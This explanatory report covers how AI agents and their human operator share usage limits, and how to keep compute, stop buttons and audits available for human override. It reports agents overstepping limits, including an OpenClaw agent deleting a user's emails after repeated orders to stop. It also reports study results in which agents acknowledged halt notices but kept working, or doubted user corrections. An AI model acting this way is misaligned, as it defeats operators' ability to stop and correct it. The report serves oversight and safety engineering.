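# Reserving compute for human override in multi-agent systems: budgets, priority queues and preemption

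## How agents and their operator come to share one limit

Reserving compute for human override means setting aside part of a limited supply of AI model use, so that the operator of a group of AI agents can still step in when the agents are using all the rest. The operator is the person responsible for the agents and entitled to override them, which means to stop, pause, redirect, inspect or repair their work. Some overrides need no model, such as switching off the computer an agent runs on. But an operator who wants to know what twenty agents did overnight will probably have a model read the logs, and an operator who tells an agent to undo its last change needs that agent's model to respond. These requests usually go to the same company as the agents' own requests, on the same account and under the same limits, so if the agents have used up a limit, the company rejects the operator's requests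 too.

### What agents use, and on whose account

The *Agent SDK overview* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an application that plans its own steps to finish a task and calls tools to carry them out. Anthropic's Hannah Moran gave a shorter definition at a workshop, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." The loop is the part of this definition that matters for usage limits.

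To run an agent, a program sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text or with a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a file. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. Anthropic gives the example of an agent asked to fix failing tests in one file of code. On the first call, the model has the tests run, and three fail. On the second, it opens two files. On the third, it edits one of them and has the tests run again, and they pass. On the fourth, it reports that it has finished. A one-sentence instruction has led to four model calls, and a larger job can involve dozens of tool calls in a row without further human input.

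The calls also get longer. According to Anthropic's guide to costs, its coding agent, Claude Code, sends the full conversation with every request. Providers measure model use in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. If a conversation starts at 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the tenth request carries 28,000 tokens and the ten requests together total 190,000. Providers reduce this burden by caching, or keeping a processed copy of the repeated text. Caching helps more with the per-minute limit on input than with the budget because, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, text the model reads from the cache does not count toward that limit, but the company still charges for it at a reduced price.

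An agent can hand parts of its task to other agents, called subagents, which it starts itself. Each subagent has its own conversation and makes its own requests, and Anthropic notes that these count toward the same usage limits as the conversation that started it. Subagents can start further subagents, down to a set depth. Anthropic's 2025 engineering account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, describes a lead agent that typically starts three to five subagents at once, though early versions started 50 for simple questions. It also reports that single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. These ratios come from one company's products and older models, so they are more useful as a sign of scale than for planning.

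Claude can now also write a script that directs many subagents, which Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow. According to *Ingest*, where zby summarises the documentation, such a script can start up to 1,000 subagents in a run, with up to 16 working at once. The limit of 16 is a concurrency limit, which is counted in slots that each run one request at a time. When every slot is busy, the next request has to wait for one to free up, even if the account has tokens left.

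Agents' use and their operator's use count against one account because providers mostly measure use by who pays. Anthropic sets its limits for the whole organisation. OpenAI sets them for the organisation and for each project within it, and states that they do not apply per user. On Anthropic's team subscriptions, each member has a personal allowance that resets on a five-hour and a weekly window, but Claude Code and ordinary chat both draw on it. A developer who opens a chat window to work out why an agent is misbehaving therefore uses the same allowance as the agent.

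This seldom caused trouble when only people used an account. Pan argues in *The Rate Limit You Set for Humans* that companies chose their limits for callers who type and click, and describes an agent that uses up a limit of 100 requests a minute in three seconds. That scenario is an illustration, and its pace of thirty milliseconds a step is much too fast for a large model, but slower agents can also exceed the limit. Twenty agents that each make one request every ten seconds send 120 requests a minute, and they work without breaks.

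### The running example

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which twenty agents and one operator share an account limited to 200,000 input tokens a minute and $1,000 a month. Input tokens make up the text sent to the model, and output tokens make up its reply. When the agents use the full 200,000 tokens a minute, each sends 10,000 and costs $2 an hour, including output.

The price is invented but plausible. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code across its business customers at around $13 per developer per active day, and one of these agents would cost that much in six and a half hours.

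### How a rate limit refills

The limit of 200,000 tokens a minute is a rate limit, which caps use per minute with an allowance that refills continuously. Providers usually set separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, and whichever limit the caller reaches first blocks further requests. In OpenAI's example, an account is allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would reach the request limit after using only 2,000 tokens.

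Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket. The method is older than language models, and the "tokens" in its name are units of permission. A basic version, such as the one freeCodeCamp teaches, charges one unit for each request. To limit text rather than requests, the provider charges one unit for each token of text. A bucket has a capacity, which decides how large a burst it can absorb, and a refill rate, which decides how much use it can sustain. In the running example, let the capacity be 200,000 and the refill rate 200,000 a minute, or about 3,333 a second. The bucket then works like this:

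1. It starts full, with a balance of 200,000.
2. When a request arrives, the provider compares its size with the balance. If the balance is large enough, the provider admits the request and subtracts its size.
3. If the balance is too small, the provider refuses the request with an error, usually adding how many seconds to wait. The balance stays as it was.
4. All the while the balance grows by 3,333 a second until it reaches 200,000, where it stops. A quiet hour earns no more than a quiet minute.

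If the balance is *B* and nobody sends anything for *s* seconds, the new balance is the smaller of 200,000 and *B* + 3,333*s*.

Suppose all twenty agents send a request of 10,000 tokens at the same moment. The provider admits them all and the balance falls to zero. A second later, the operator asks a model to summarise a log, which takes 20,000 tokens. The balance is only 3,333, so the provider refuses. If the account were otherwise quiet, the operator would have to wait five more seconds. But the agents have more requests ready, and one of them takes 10,000 tokens every three seconds, as soon as the balance reaches that amount, so it never reaches 20,000. As long as the agents keep this up, the operator's retries all fail, because a plain token bucket has no queue and small requests can get in ahead of large ones. Retrying faster may make things worse, since OpenAI counts failed requests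 toward the per-minute limit.

If the operator can stop the agents by some other route, the rate limit recovers quickly. An empty bucket that refills undisturbed holds enough for the log after six seconds and is full after a minute, however heavily the agents used the account that morning.

### How a total cap stays spent

The $1,000 a month is a total cap, which limits use or spending over hours, a week or a month. No allowance is restored until the cap resets. Twenty agents at $2 an hour each cost $40 an hour, so they spend $1,000 in 25 hours. If they start at 9 a.m. on the first of a 30-day month, the money runs out at 10 a.m. on the second, with more than 28 days left.

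What the operator gets by stopping the agents depends on when that happens.

| Operator stops all 20 agents after | Spent | Left under the cap | What the operator can then use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $400 | $600 | 20,000 input tokens within 6 seconds, the full rate within a minute |
| 24 hours | $960 | $40 | The same rate, until the $40 runs out |
| 25 hours | $1,000 | $0 | Nothing before the first of next month, unless someone raises the cap |

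Real caps behave like the bottom row. When an organisation reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, Anthropic pauses the organisation's use until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit sooner. The error has the same type as a rate-limit error but gives no waiting time, and every retry fails until access resumes. An operator who mistakes it for a rate limit may keep waiting for access that will not resume for weeks. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes much the same rule for the hard limits that customers set themselves. Requests fail until someone raises or removes the limit or the next monthly cycle begins. The cut-off lags a little, so spending can slightly exceed the limit.

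Anthropic tells customers who use Claude in Slack to wait out a rate limit, usually for a few seconds, and to ask an administrator to raise a spend limit. Raising the spend limit does not clear a rate limit, and slowing the agents down does not recover money already spent. An operator who can raise the spend limit can be back at work in minutes, but one who needs someone else with billing rights on a Saturday night is locked out until they find that person.

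Totals do run out this way in practice. *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, chief executive of Maxio, wasted $1,000 in tokens over one weekend, as much as the whole monthly cap in the running example. The US Army announced unlimited tokens for its staff in May 2026 and had exhausted the shared pool by mid-June, according to an email quoted in *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn't* (Weisberger, 2026). The Army then brought limits back. Weisberger writes that the annual package was reportedly 100 million tokens. The twenty agents, at 12 million input tokens an hour, would use that up in a little over eight hours.

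Both reports show how fast a shared total can run out, but neither describes agents locking out a supervisor, and the Army's trouble came from staff it had urged to use AI more. The usual remedy, a cap on each user, may not prevent such a lockout. Uber capped each employee at $1,500 a month, as Landymore (2026) reported in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. That stops one heavy user from emptying everybody's budget, but if an employee's agents draw on the same $1,500, the employee and the agents still share a limit.

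When a dynamic workflow reaches the usage limit of a Claude subscription, its agents normally wait, then resume automatically shortly after the limit resets. An operator who has waited for the same reset has to act before the agents use up the new allowance.

### Reserve, priority and preemption

A reserve is capacity that agents may not use, so it stays available to the operator when all other capacity is in use. Priority moves the operator's request ahead of the agents' waiting requests, so it gets the next capacity that becomes free. Preemption stops agent work that is already running, so the operator does not have to wait for it to finish.

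Budgets, priority queues and preemption can each help when slots or tokens per minute are short, because that capacity keeps coming back and only has to be allocated. Under a monthly cap, priority and preemption can slow the agents' spending while money remains, but they can't recover money already spent. Once the cap is used up, the operator has only the money that someone reserved before the agents could spend it.

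## Listing what the operator must be able to do

Before reserving compute, the operator should list what the reserve must support: stopping one agent, stopping all of them, correcting one, finding out what they did, and undoing it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, is a reasonable starting point. It records which actions need the user's approval, whether the user can withdraw that approval, how the user can watch the agent work, and what stop controls exist. To plan capacity, the operator must also write down the resources each item on the list uses.

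### What each override consumes

Some overrides use no model tokens. The operator can kill the agent's process, revoke the key it uses to call the model, or pause the queue that hands out new jobs, and all of these work even when the rate limit has been reached and the budget is spent. But killing a process can lose unsaved work, revoking a key locks out an operator who uses the same one, and pausing a queue doesn't stop jobs already running.

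A correction, such as "leave the database alone and fix the tests", reaches the model only at the agent's next model call, when the program sends it the updated conversation. In the running example, each agent makes about one call a minute, so a correction can wait about a minute even if nothing else delays it.

Asking a model what the agents did takes far more compute. A long coding session can reach 100,000 tokens, the length used for most of the tests in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). If all twenty agents have sessions of that length, a model has to read 2 million tokens to review them. With every agent stopped, that uses the account's whole rate limit for ten minutes and costs roughly $7 at the agents' token price. Repair can use a comparable amount. If the repairing agent starts with a conversation of 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, thirty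 calls use 1.17 million tokens, which takes nearly six minutes at the full limit and costs about $4.

| Override | What it needs | Likely wait | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the process | Access to the machine | Seconds, once the operator reaches it | The operator is elsewhere, or the task resumes when the program restarts |
| Revoke the key | Access to the provider's account page | Seconds to minutes | Commands already running on the machine carry on |
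| Pause the queue | Access to the scheduler | None for new jobs | Running jobs carry on |
| Send a correction | One model call by the agent, 10,000 tokens in the example | Until the running tool finishes, then up to a minute or so | The message waits, or the model reads it and carries on regardless |
| Ask a model what the agents did | About 100,000 tokens for each long session | Half a minute a session at the full rate, far longer while agents compete | The provider refuses the request, or the money has run out |
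| Have a model repair the work | Many calls, over a million tokens in the example | Minutes to hours | The budget runs out with the repair half done |

According to the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), some interrupted tasks do resume after a restart, as in the first row. That helps after a power cut but is unwelcome after an emergency stop, so the operator should know beforehand which kinds of stop are final.

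The waits for review and repair apply only when a model does the work. An operator can search a log for the word "delete" or restore yesterday's copy of a folder without using any tokens. These manual methods are worth setting up for the most damaging things an agent could do.

### Where a typed "stop" can wait

Typing "stop" into a chat feels like flipping a switch. Whether it works like one depends on the program that runs the agent. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a page of its documentation, an ordinary message that arrives while the agent is busy goes through one of four modes:

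- **Steer**, the default, adds the message to the run in progress, and the model reads it at its next call. If the run can't accept it, the message waits for the run to end.
- **Followup** holds each message until the run ends, then gives it a turn of its own.
- **Collect** also holds messages until the run ends, then combines those that are compatible into one turn.
- **Interrupt** aborts the run and starts on the newest message.

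So only steer and interrupt can reach an agent while it is working, and only interrupt ends the run.

Steering does not abort a tool that is already running. Suppose the model has asked for three commands in sequence, the first takes four minutes, and the operator types "stop" after one minute. The first command runs for its remaining three minutes. OpenClaw then skips the other two, records that neither ran, and passes the operator's message to the model. If the model had asked for the three commands in parallel, all three would have run to the end. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that this keeps each tool request paired with a result and avoids discarding a new plan before any of it has run. The same page states, "Stopping already-running work is a different intent from redirecting future work," a distinction that matters to an operator.

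OpenClaw sets no default deadline for any of this. A steering message stays queued even if the tool runs longer than two minutes. The web interface offers a "Send now" link that interrupts some kinds of running tools without ending the run, but it doesn't interrupt commands that the agent has put in the background.

Other companies have built steering in much the same way. GitHub's *steering and queueing* describes how Copilot queues a steering message and inserts it just before the next model request. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, which covers the GPT-6 models, warns that an accepted message has only been queued, and that steering neither cancels tools that have started nor undoes earlier actions. If the model is waiting for a tool result from the customer's program, the message waits too. Queued messages exist only on the current connection, so an operator whose connection drops can't assume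 the correction got through.

A shortage of tokens lengthens the wait, because the correction can reach the agent only through a model call after the tool finishes. If the monthly cap is spent, that call never happens. The agent can't choose a new action either, but a command it has already started, such as a script that deletes files in a loop, can run to completion because it needs no tokens.

OpenClaw handles its stop command, `/stop`, separately, without needing a model to read it. The command cancels the user's queued messages before the active run, so that no queued message can start new work in a half-stopped session. OpenClaw reports whether the cancellation worked, but it gives no such confirmation for a request to stop in ordinary words if it queues the request or uses it to steer the run. The command also needs a connection to the machine. In the September release, if a user presses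 Stop while disconnected, OpenClaw doesn't receive the request until the connection returns.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent started deleting. Yue's screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes, show her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she reportedly had to terminate it there.

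Yue said the real inbox was much larger than the toy one she had practised on, and that its size triggered compaction. When a conversation nears the maximum length a model can take in at once, the program compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote.

Nothing in Yue's description suggests that a usage limit delayed her messages, and the agent had enough tokens to keep working, so reserving half the account's usage limit for her would not have saved any emails. The case is relevant here because the override that worked was the one that didn't need a model.

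The lost instruction explains why the agent began deleting, but it is a poor explanation of why three orders to stop had no effect. Two other reasons are more likely. OpenClaw already aborted a run when it received the word "stop" on its own, as another user told Yue in a reply reproduced by PC Gamer (2026). None of her messages consisted of that word alone, so OpenClaw may have passed them on as ordinary conversation. The queue mode may then have held them back. A third-party setup guide from around March 2026, *streaming and queue mode*, lists collect as the default, and in that mode ordinary messages wait until the turn ends. Nobody has published which mode Yue's agent was using, so this is a guess. PC Gamer also allowed that the episode might not be real, and the public evidence consists of Yue's own posts and screenshots.

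OpenClaw's developers expanded the stop phrases in a beta release numbered for 24 February, the day after Yue's post. It accepts "stop openclaw" with any amount of emphatic punctuation and treats "do not do that" as a stop, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Two of Yue's three orders would now abort the run. The third, "Stop don't do anything", is not on the list in the notes, and the message must still contain only the stop phrase. A longer list helps, but a button is safer because people in a panic will keep typing things that aren't on the list.

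Experiments support Yue's account of the lost instruction. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation by giving the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, they had it compacted into a summary, then told the agent to continue but did not give it permission to delete anything. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

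They also tried repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction, which is roughly what an alert operator would do. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions.

Losses seem to be smaller in ordinary work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints and found that the summaries dropped 19% of them. The summaries dropped about 6% of the constraints on what to build, 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. "Ask me before deleting" is a constraint on how to work, a kind that summaries often lose. An operator who depends on such a rule should enforce it in the program, for example by withholding the delete tool until someone approves.

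### Whether a model acts on a correction

Suppose the message gets through. The model still has to change course, and two studies have tested whether models do.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a benchmark called InterruptBench from 165 web tasks, such as comparing routes on a map or managing an online shop. They rewrote each task so that the opening request lacked a detail, contained a mistake or included a condition the user didn't want, and a later message corrected it. They ran the flawed request once to see how many actions the agent took, then replayed the run and inserted the correction 60% of the way through. An agent succeeded only if its final result matched the corrected request.

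When the message added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 55% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38%. The three open-weight models succeeded in between 23% and 30%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message. Without the message, Opus succeeded in about 13% of the same tasks.

The study has no comparison run in which the agent had the complete request from the start, and some tasks may have been too hard for Opus in any case, so we can't conclude that Opus ignored 45% of corrections. All six models are also about a year old or more.

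In one of the failures, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent could acknowledge the new starting point but leave the old one in the map's form, and so report times for the wrong journey. A reply such as "Understood, starting from Randyland" shows only that the model received the message, so the operator has to look at the form to know whether the agent acted on it.

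Zou and colleagues also varied the timing. Opus did somewhat better with late corrections, scoring 57% when the message came 80% of the way through and 47% when it came 20% of the way through. They conclude that smaller models do worse the later the message comes, but Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical published scores at three of the four timings, on every website. That looks like a copying error, so the comparison needs repeating.

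In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues interrupted reasoning models as they worked on mathematics and programming problems. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers cut the chain at points from 10% to 90% of its usual length and inserted a correction to the problem, an order to answer at once, or a request to hurry.

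Late corrections lowered accuracy by up to 60%. About 80% of the errors after a correction at the 30% point showed what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questioned whether the correction was right and returned to its original reasoning. When they added a few sentences, written as if by the model, confirming that the correction came from the user, the problem disappeared on the easier mathematics sets and shrank on the harder ones.

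The order to answer at once matters more for capacity. On hard problems, models that had to stop reasoning early often kept reasoning in the answer, which grew to as much as ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, they sometimes reasoned in code comments. An operator who tells a model to wrap up may therefore free fewer tokens than expected. Requests to hurry shortened the output of most models, but on harder problems some stopped reasoning almost immediately and answered wrongly.

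The tests used single problems without tools, and most of the models were small and openly downloadable. Wu and colleagues could not run the full test on commercial models because the providers don't let customers edit the reasoning midway. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model they tested, showed the same faults, and when asked to hurry it abandoned its reasoning more often than the smaller GPT-OSS model did.

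Both studies test changes to a task, while *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests an order to halt. Agents were checking a server's disk space, memory and load when a notice told them to issue no further commands. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 trials. In half the trials the notice was buried in the output of a command, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its trials.

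These models are old and the task was harmless. Newer models may well obey more often, but even 80% is low for an emergency stop. Because obedience ranged from 0% to 80% on the same task, an operator would have to test each new model before relying on it to obey.

### A stop that needs no model call

Munirathinam also tested a stop that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The program running the agent checked for the halt notice and ended the loop itself. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23% when the same task relied on the models to cooperate. The result is predictable, as an emergency stop should be, because a program that has ended the loop sends the model nothing more and carries out none of its requests.

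The operator should be able to stop an agent without depending on a model call, whether the agent's own or a supervising model's. This means a button or fixed command that the program handles directly, backed by a way to kill the process, and any commands it has started, on the machine where they run. Typed corrections should be listed separately, for mistakes that unfold slowly enough that the operator can wait for a tool to finish and a model to respond.

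Stopping the agents first also suits the limits, because the operator can then review and correct their work without competing with them for compute. The reserve is for this review and correction. In the running example, one full review and one long repair take over 3 million tokens, or about $11.

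## Finding every limit the operator shares with the agents

An operator may plan to reach a model through a chat window to review logs, a coding tool to repair work and a script to search records. If all three use the same account, one exhausted limit can block all three. An audit identifies the limits each override depends on and checks whether the agents' usage also counts toward those limits.

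### How to carry out the audit

A meter, in this section, is any count that a provider checks before it accepts a request, whether of requests, tokens or dollars. The operator goes through the list of overrides one at a time:

1. Name the program that would carry out the override.
2. Find out which account pays for that program's model use.
3. Find out which key or sign-in the program uses. Check this on the machine itself, because a forgotten setting can change it.
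4. Write down the model.
5. List every meter the provider applies to that account, key and model.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the agents, including subagents and scheduled jobs that run when nobody is watching.
7. Mark each meter that appears on both lists, and note whether it refills within a minute or stays spent until a reset.
8. Send a small request by the operator's route and confirm which account it counted against.

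Suppose that the agents in the running example use the company's API account, meaning the account through which programs call the model and pay by the token. The operator has a key on the same account, and also a personal subscription seat for chat. The audit then gives this result:

| Override | Account and key | Meters shared with the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a process | None | None |
| Send a correction | Company account, the agent's own key | All of them |
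| Review logs with the agents' model | Company account, operator's key | Tokens per minute and the monthly cap |
| Review logs with a model that has its own rate limit | Company account, operator's key | The monthly cap |
| Review logs in chat | Operator's subscription seat | None, unless an agent is signed in with that seat |

A separate API key lets the operator revoke the agents' key without being locked out, but it adds no capacity, because providers apply most usage limits at a level above the individual key. Google, for instance, applies its rate limits per project, not per key.

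### Anthropic's API limits

Anthropic applies its per-minute limits separately to each class of model. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 share one combined allowance, so an operator who switches between them is still competing with the agents. Opus 5.5 has its own allowance, so switching to it would help. Switching models does not avoid the monthly spend cap, which covers every model the organisation uses.

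For smaller customers, the spend cap is likely to be the tighter limit. The table below combines Anthropic's standard limits with the running example's price of about $3.33 per million input tokens, including output.

| Anthropic tier | Monthly spend cap | Opus 5.5 input tokens per minute | Time to spend the cap at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 2,000,000 | 75 minutes |
| Build | $1,000 | 5,000,000 | 1 hour |
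| Scale | $200,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 hours |

An organisation in the Build tier could therefore spend its monthly budget in an hour without exceeding its input rate limit. Runaway agents there are more likely to lock the operator out for weeks than for seconds.

Caching can let agents process more tokens than the operator under the same limit. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute that reads 80% of its input from the cache can process 10 million tokens a minute, because the 8 million cached tokens don't count. Agents benefit at almost every step because they keep resending the same conversation, but an operator who gives a model a log it has not seen before does not. If 80% of an agent's 10,000-token request comes from the cache, the request uses 2,000 tokens of the limit, so a new 100,000-token log uses as much as fifty such requests. An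 audit that compares raw token totals will therefore understate how much of the limit the operator needs.

Anthropic may also enforce a per-minute limit over a shorter interval. Its example is 60 requests a minute enforced as one a second. Under that limit, an operator who sends twenty review requests at once could hit the limit even if the account is otherwise idle.

#### Ramp limits

A ramp limit caps how fast an organisation's use of a model can grow, and it can block requests even when use is well below the rate limit. Anthropic sets the ramp limit by adding a fixed step to the organisation's highest recent per-minute use of the model. The limit rises with successful use until it reaches the rate limit, and falls after a quieter period, though never below a starting amount. Anthropic counts input and output tokens separately and excludes tokens read from the cache.

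This matters to an operator because a review is a sudden burst. Suppose the operator stops all twenty agents and asks a model that nobody has used lately to read their 2 million tokens of logs. The rate limit for that model is 2 million a minute, so the job looks as if it should take one minute. But say the starting amount and the step are both 100,000 tokens. The organisation can then use 100,000 tokens in the first minute, 200,000 in the second and 300,000 in the third, and the model finishes reading in the sixth. (These figures are invented. Anthropic varies the real ones by model and usually states them in the error message.)

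A reserve model with its own rate limit may be cold when the operator needs it. The agents' model will have a high recent peak, which the operator can use by starting the review soon after stopping the agents. Where the need for a separate limit conflicts with the need for a warm model, I would rather the operator measured both models than guessed, but a review spread over several minutes suits either.

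#### Workspaces and their gaps

An Anthropic customer can divide its organisation into workspaces and give each one limits lower than the organisation's, which is one way to create a reserve. A workspace without its own limits has the organisation's. The organisation's limits still apply to all workspaces combined, even when the workspace limits add up to more, so moving the operator into a separate workspace does not by itself stop the operator and the agents from sharing a limit.

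Anthropic warns that a spend limit on the default workspace might not count or stop some kinds of use. These include the test area of its web console, sessions of Managed Agents (agents that Anthropic hosts) and Claude Code when a member signs in with a console account. Suppose the company in the running example sets an $800 limit on the default workspace and expects to have $200 left for emergencies. If some of the agents are Managed Agents sessions, they may carry on past $800 and use the other $200. The organisation's limit does count all of this use, but reaching it stops the operator too.

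An administrator can read the limits with a program through Anthropic's *Rate Limits API*. It returns each group of models that share a limit, which settles step 5 of the audit. For a workspace, it returns only the limits that differ from the organisation's, so if an entry is missing, the organisation's limit applies. The API requires an administrator's key, which individual accounts can't get. For step 8, each response from the model includes the identifier of the workspace that the request counted against.

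#### What the errors mean

An operator whose request fails during an emergency has to know whether to wait, slow down or find someone with billing rights. Anthropic distinguishes the causes as follows:

| Error | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 429 with a waiting time | Rate limit | Stop the agents and wait |
| 429 with the code `ramp_limit_exceeded` | Use grew too fast | Wait, then build up gradually |
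| 429 with the code `enforced_spend_limit_reached` | The tier's monthly cap | Obtain a higher limit |
| 400 with a message about "specified" usage limits | A spend limit the customer set | Raise or remove it |

Claude Code, which has its own workspace, is an exception. A request over that workspace's limit can produce a 429 error with a waiting time, so a problem there may not clear by itself even when the error includes one.

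Even an operator who shares no limit with the agents has no guarantee of service. Anthropic describes its limits as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums", and Google does not guarantee the capacity its rate limits specify. OpenAI returns a separate error when a model is temporarily overloaded. Customers who need more certainty can pay for reserved throughput, which Google Cloud, for example, sells in fixed amounts by subscription.

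### How OpenAI and Google differ

Some families of OpenAI models also share a limit, and each organisation's limits page lists them. For some models, OpenAI applies a separate rate limit to requests with very long inputs, which may include a log review. Anthropic counts the output a model produces, whereas OpenAI counts each request as its estimated size or the maximum reply length set by the caller, whichever is larger. If each of the twenty agents sends one 10,000-token request a minute but allows replies of up to 30,000 tokens, together they use 600,000 tokens of the limit instead of 200,000. Lowering the agents' maximum reply length could free capacity for the operator at no cost.

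OpenAI also rejects requests when an organisation's traffic grows too suddenly, returning an error called `slow_down`. As a rule of thumb, an organisation using 1 million input tokens a minute should increase its usage by no more than 50% every fifteen minutes. At that pace, it would need half an hour to pass 2 million.

Google applies rate limits per project, so a separate project gives the operator a separate allowance per minute. But projects on the same billing account share a spending limit. Google's *Billing* describes a monthly cap on each account, which customers can't change. When the projects' combined spending reaches the cap, Google suspends all of them until the next monthly cycle. On a prepaid account, every key in every project stops working when the balance reaches zero. Google can also suspend access to the models over an unpaid bill for another Google Cloud service, even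 if prepaid balance remains, and an audit that looks only at AI spending would miss that bill.

Two of Google's limits have no close equivalent in the running example. One is a daily request quota, which resets at midnight Pacific time. The other, which applies to some accounts, caps spending over a rolling ten minutes, at $10 in the lowest paid tier. Twenty agents that together spend $40 an hour use $6.67 of that in ten minutes. If the operator then stops them, $3.33 is available immediately, less than half the cost of a $7 review. The rest becomes available over the next ten minutes as the agents' spending drops out of the window.

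### Limits that stop requests and alerts that don't

A customer who types "$1,000" into a box marked "monthly spend limit" might expect spending to end at $1,000. With OpenAI that depends on a second setting. Unless the customer also turns on the option to enforce a hard limit, requests continue. The audit should record what each setting does when spending reaches the amount:

| Setting | Effect |
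|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification, and requests continue |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests from the project or organisation fail |
| Anthropic spend limit set by the customer | Requests from the workspace or organisation fail, apart from the gaps in the default workspace |
| Google project spend cap | Requests from the project stop, up to about ten minutes late |
| Google billing-account cap | Requests from every project on the account stop |

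Google's project cap has had a ten-minute delay since it was introduced. In *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Stephen and Babar (2026) told customers that they would have to pay for any overspending during the delay. In the running example, that is less than $7. A group of agents spending a hundred times as fast could overspend by nearly $670, which might be the whole reserve.

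The meaning of a cap can change, as OpenAI's customers have found. When the company introduced project budgets in 2024, its settings page stated that requests beyond the budget "will be rejected", as Willison noted with relief. In the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a customer quoted later wording that described the same budget as a soft threshold that would not interrupt requests. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the change and admitted that the documentation was wrong. OpenAI now offers hard limits again. These are customers' reports, but they are a good reason to test a cap. The second customer did so with a test project, which is easy to set up, but testing a limit on a whole organisation is harder.

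### What a subscription shares

Subscriptions set an allowance per period instead of limiting dollars or tokens per minute. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan*, Pro and Max have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit, while Ultra normally has only the weekly one. Max and Ultra also have a separate weekly limit for Fable, the family of Anthropic's most capable generally available models. As on team plans, chat and Claude Code share these allowances. ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained* records that Ultra's five-hour limit was removed on 1 November 2026, so an Ultra subscriber whose agents run unchecked is interrupted less often but waits longer once the weekly allowance runs out.

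Both windows cap total usage, so stopping the agents doesn't restore any capacity before the reset. Switching models doesn't help either, unless the limit reached applies to only one model.

Step 6 of the audit takes longest on a subscription because much of the use is hard to see. Each time a scheduled task runs in Claude Code, it sends the session's whole conversation, even if the session is otherwise idle. A message from another session can do the same. Members of an agent team, which are separate Claude Code instances, keep using tokens until they exit. Anthropic estimates that a team uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when its members work in planning mode. Some of the operator's own inspection tools also draw on the plan, including the `/insights` command, which can analyse up to 200 past sessions.

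Claude Code's `/usage` command helps find these limits. It shows what share of recent use came from subagents and plugins and, according to Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, lists the heaviest scheduled loops. But it calculates this breakdown from records on one machine, so if the agents run on a server and the operator checks from a laptop, the breakdown will leave the agents out.

The operator also can't work out in advance how many tokens to leave unused. In *Claude Code Usage Limits*, Dubey (2026) describes running several coding agents at once at a software agency and notes that Anthropic's support article gives no token counts for the subscription windows. Dubey treats any exact figure as a guess or a measurement of one account on one day. An operator can leave a percentage of the weekly allowance unused, but can't check beforehand that it will cover a 2-million-token review.

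#### At the moment the allowance runs out

Anthropic is gradually introducing a small extra allowance that lets Claude Code finish the step in progress when a session reaches the five-hour limit partway through a response. The allowance doesn't cover new messages, so it can favour the agent over its supervisor. The agent can complete an edit, but an operator who then writes "undo that" has to wait for the limit to reset.

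The usual way to keep working after a plan's allowance runs out is to turn on usage credits, which are pay-as-you-go payments at API prices. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that requests then continue on the credits. It makes no exception for requests from agents, so credits that are always on are another limit the operator shares with them. An operator who turns credits on only after stopping the agents has money that the agents had no chance to spend.

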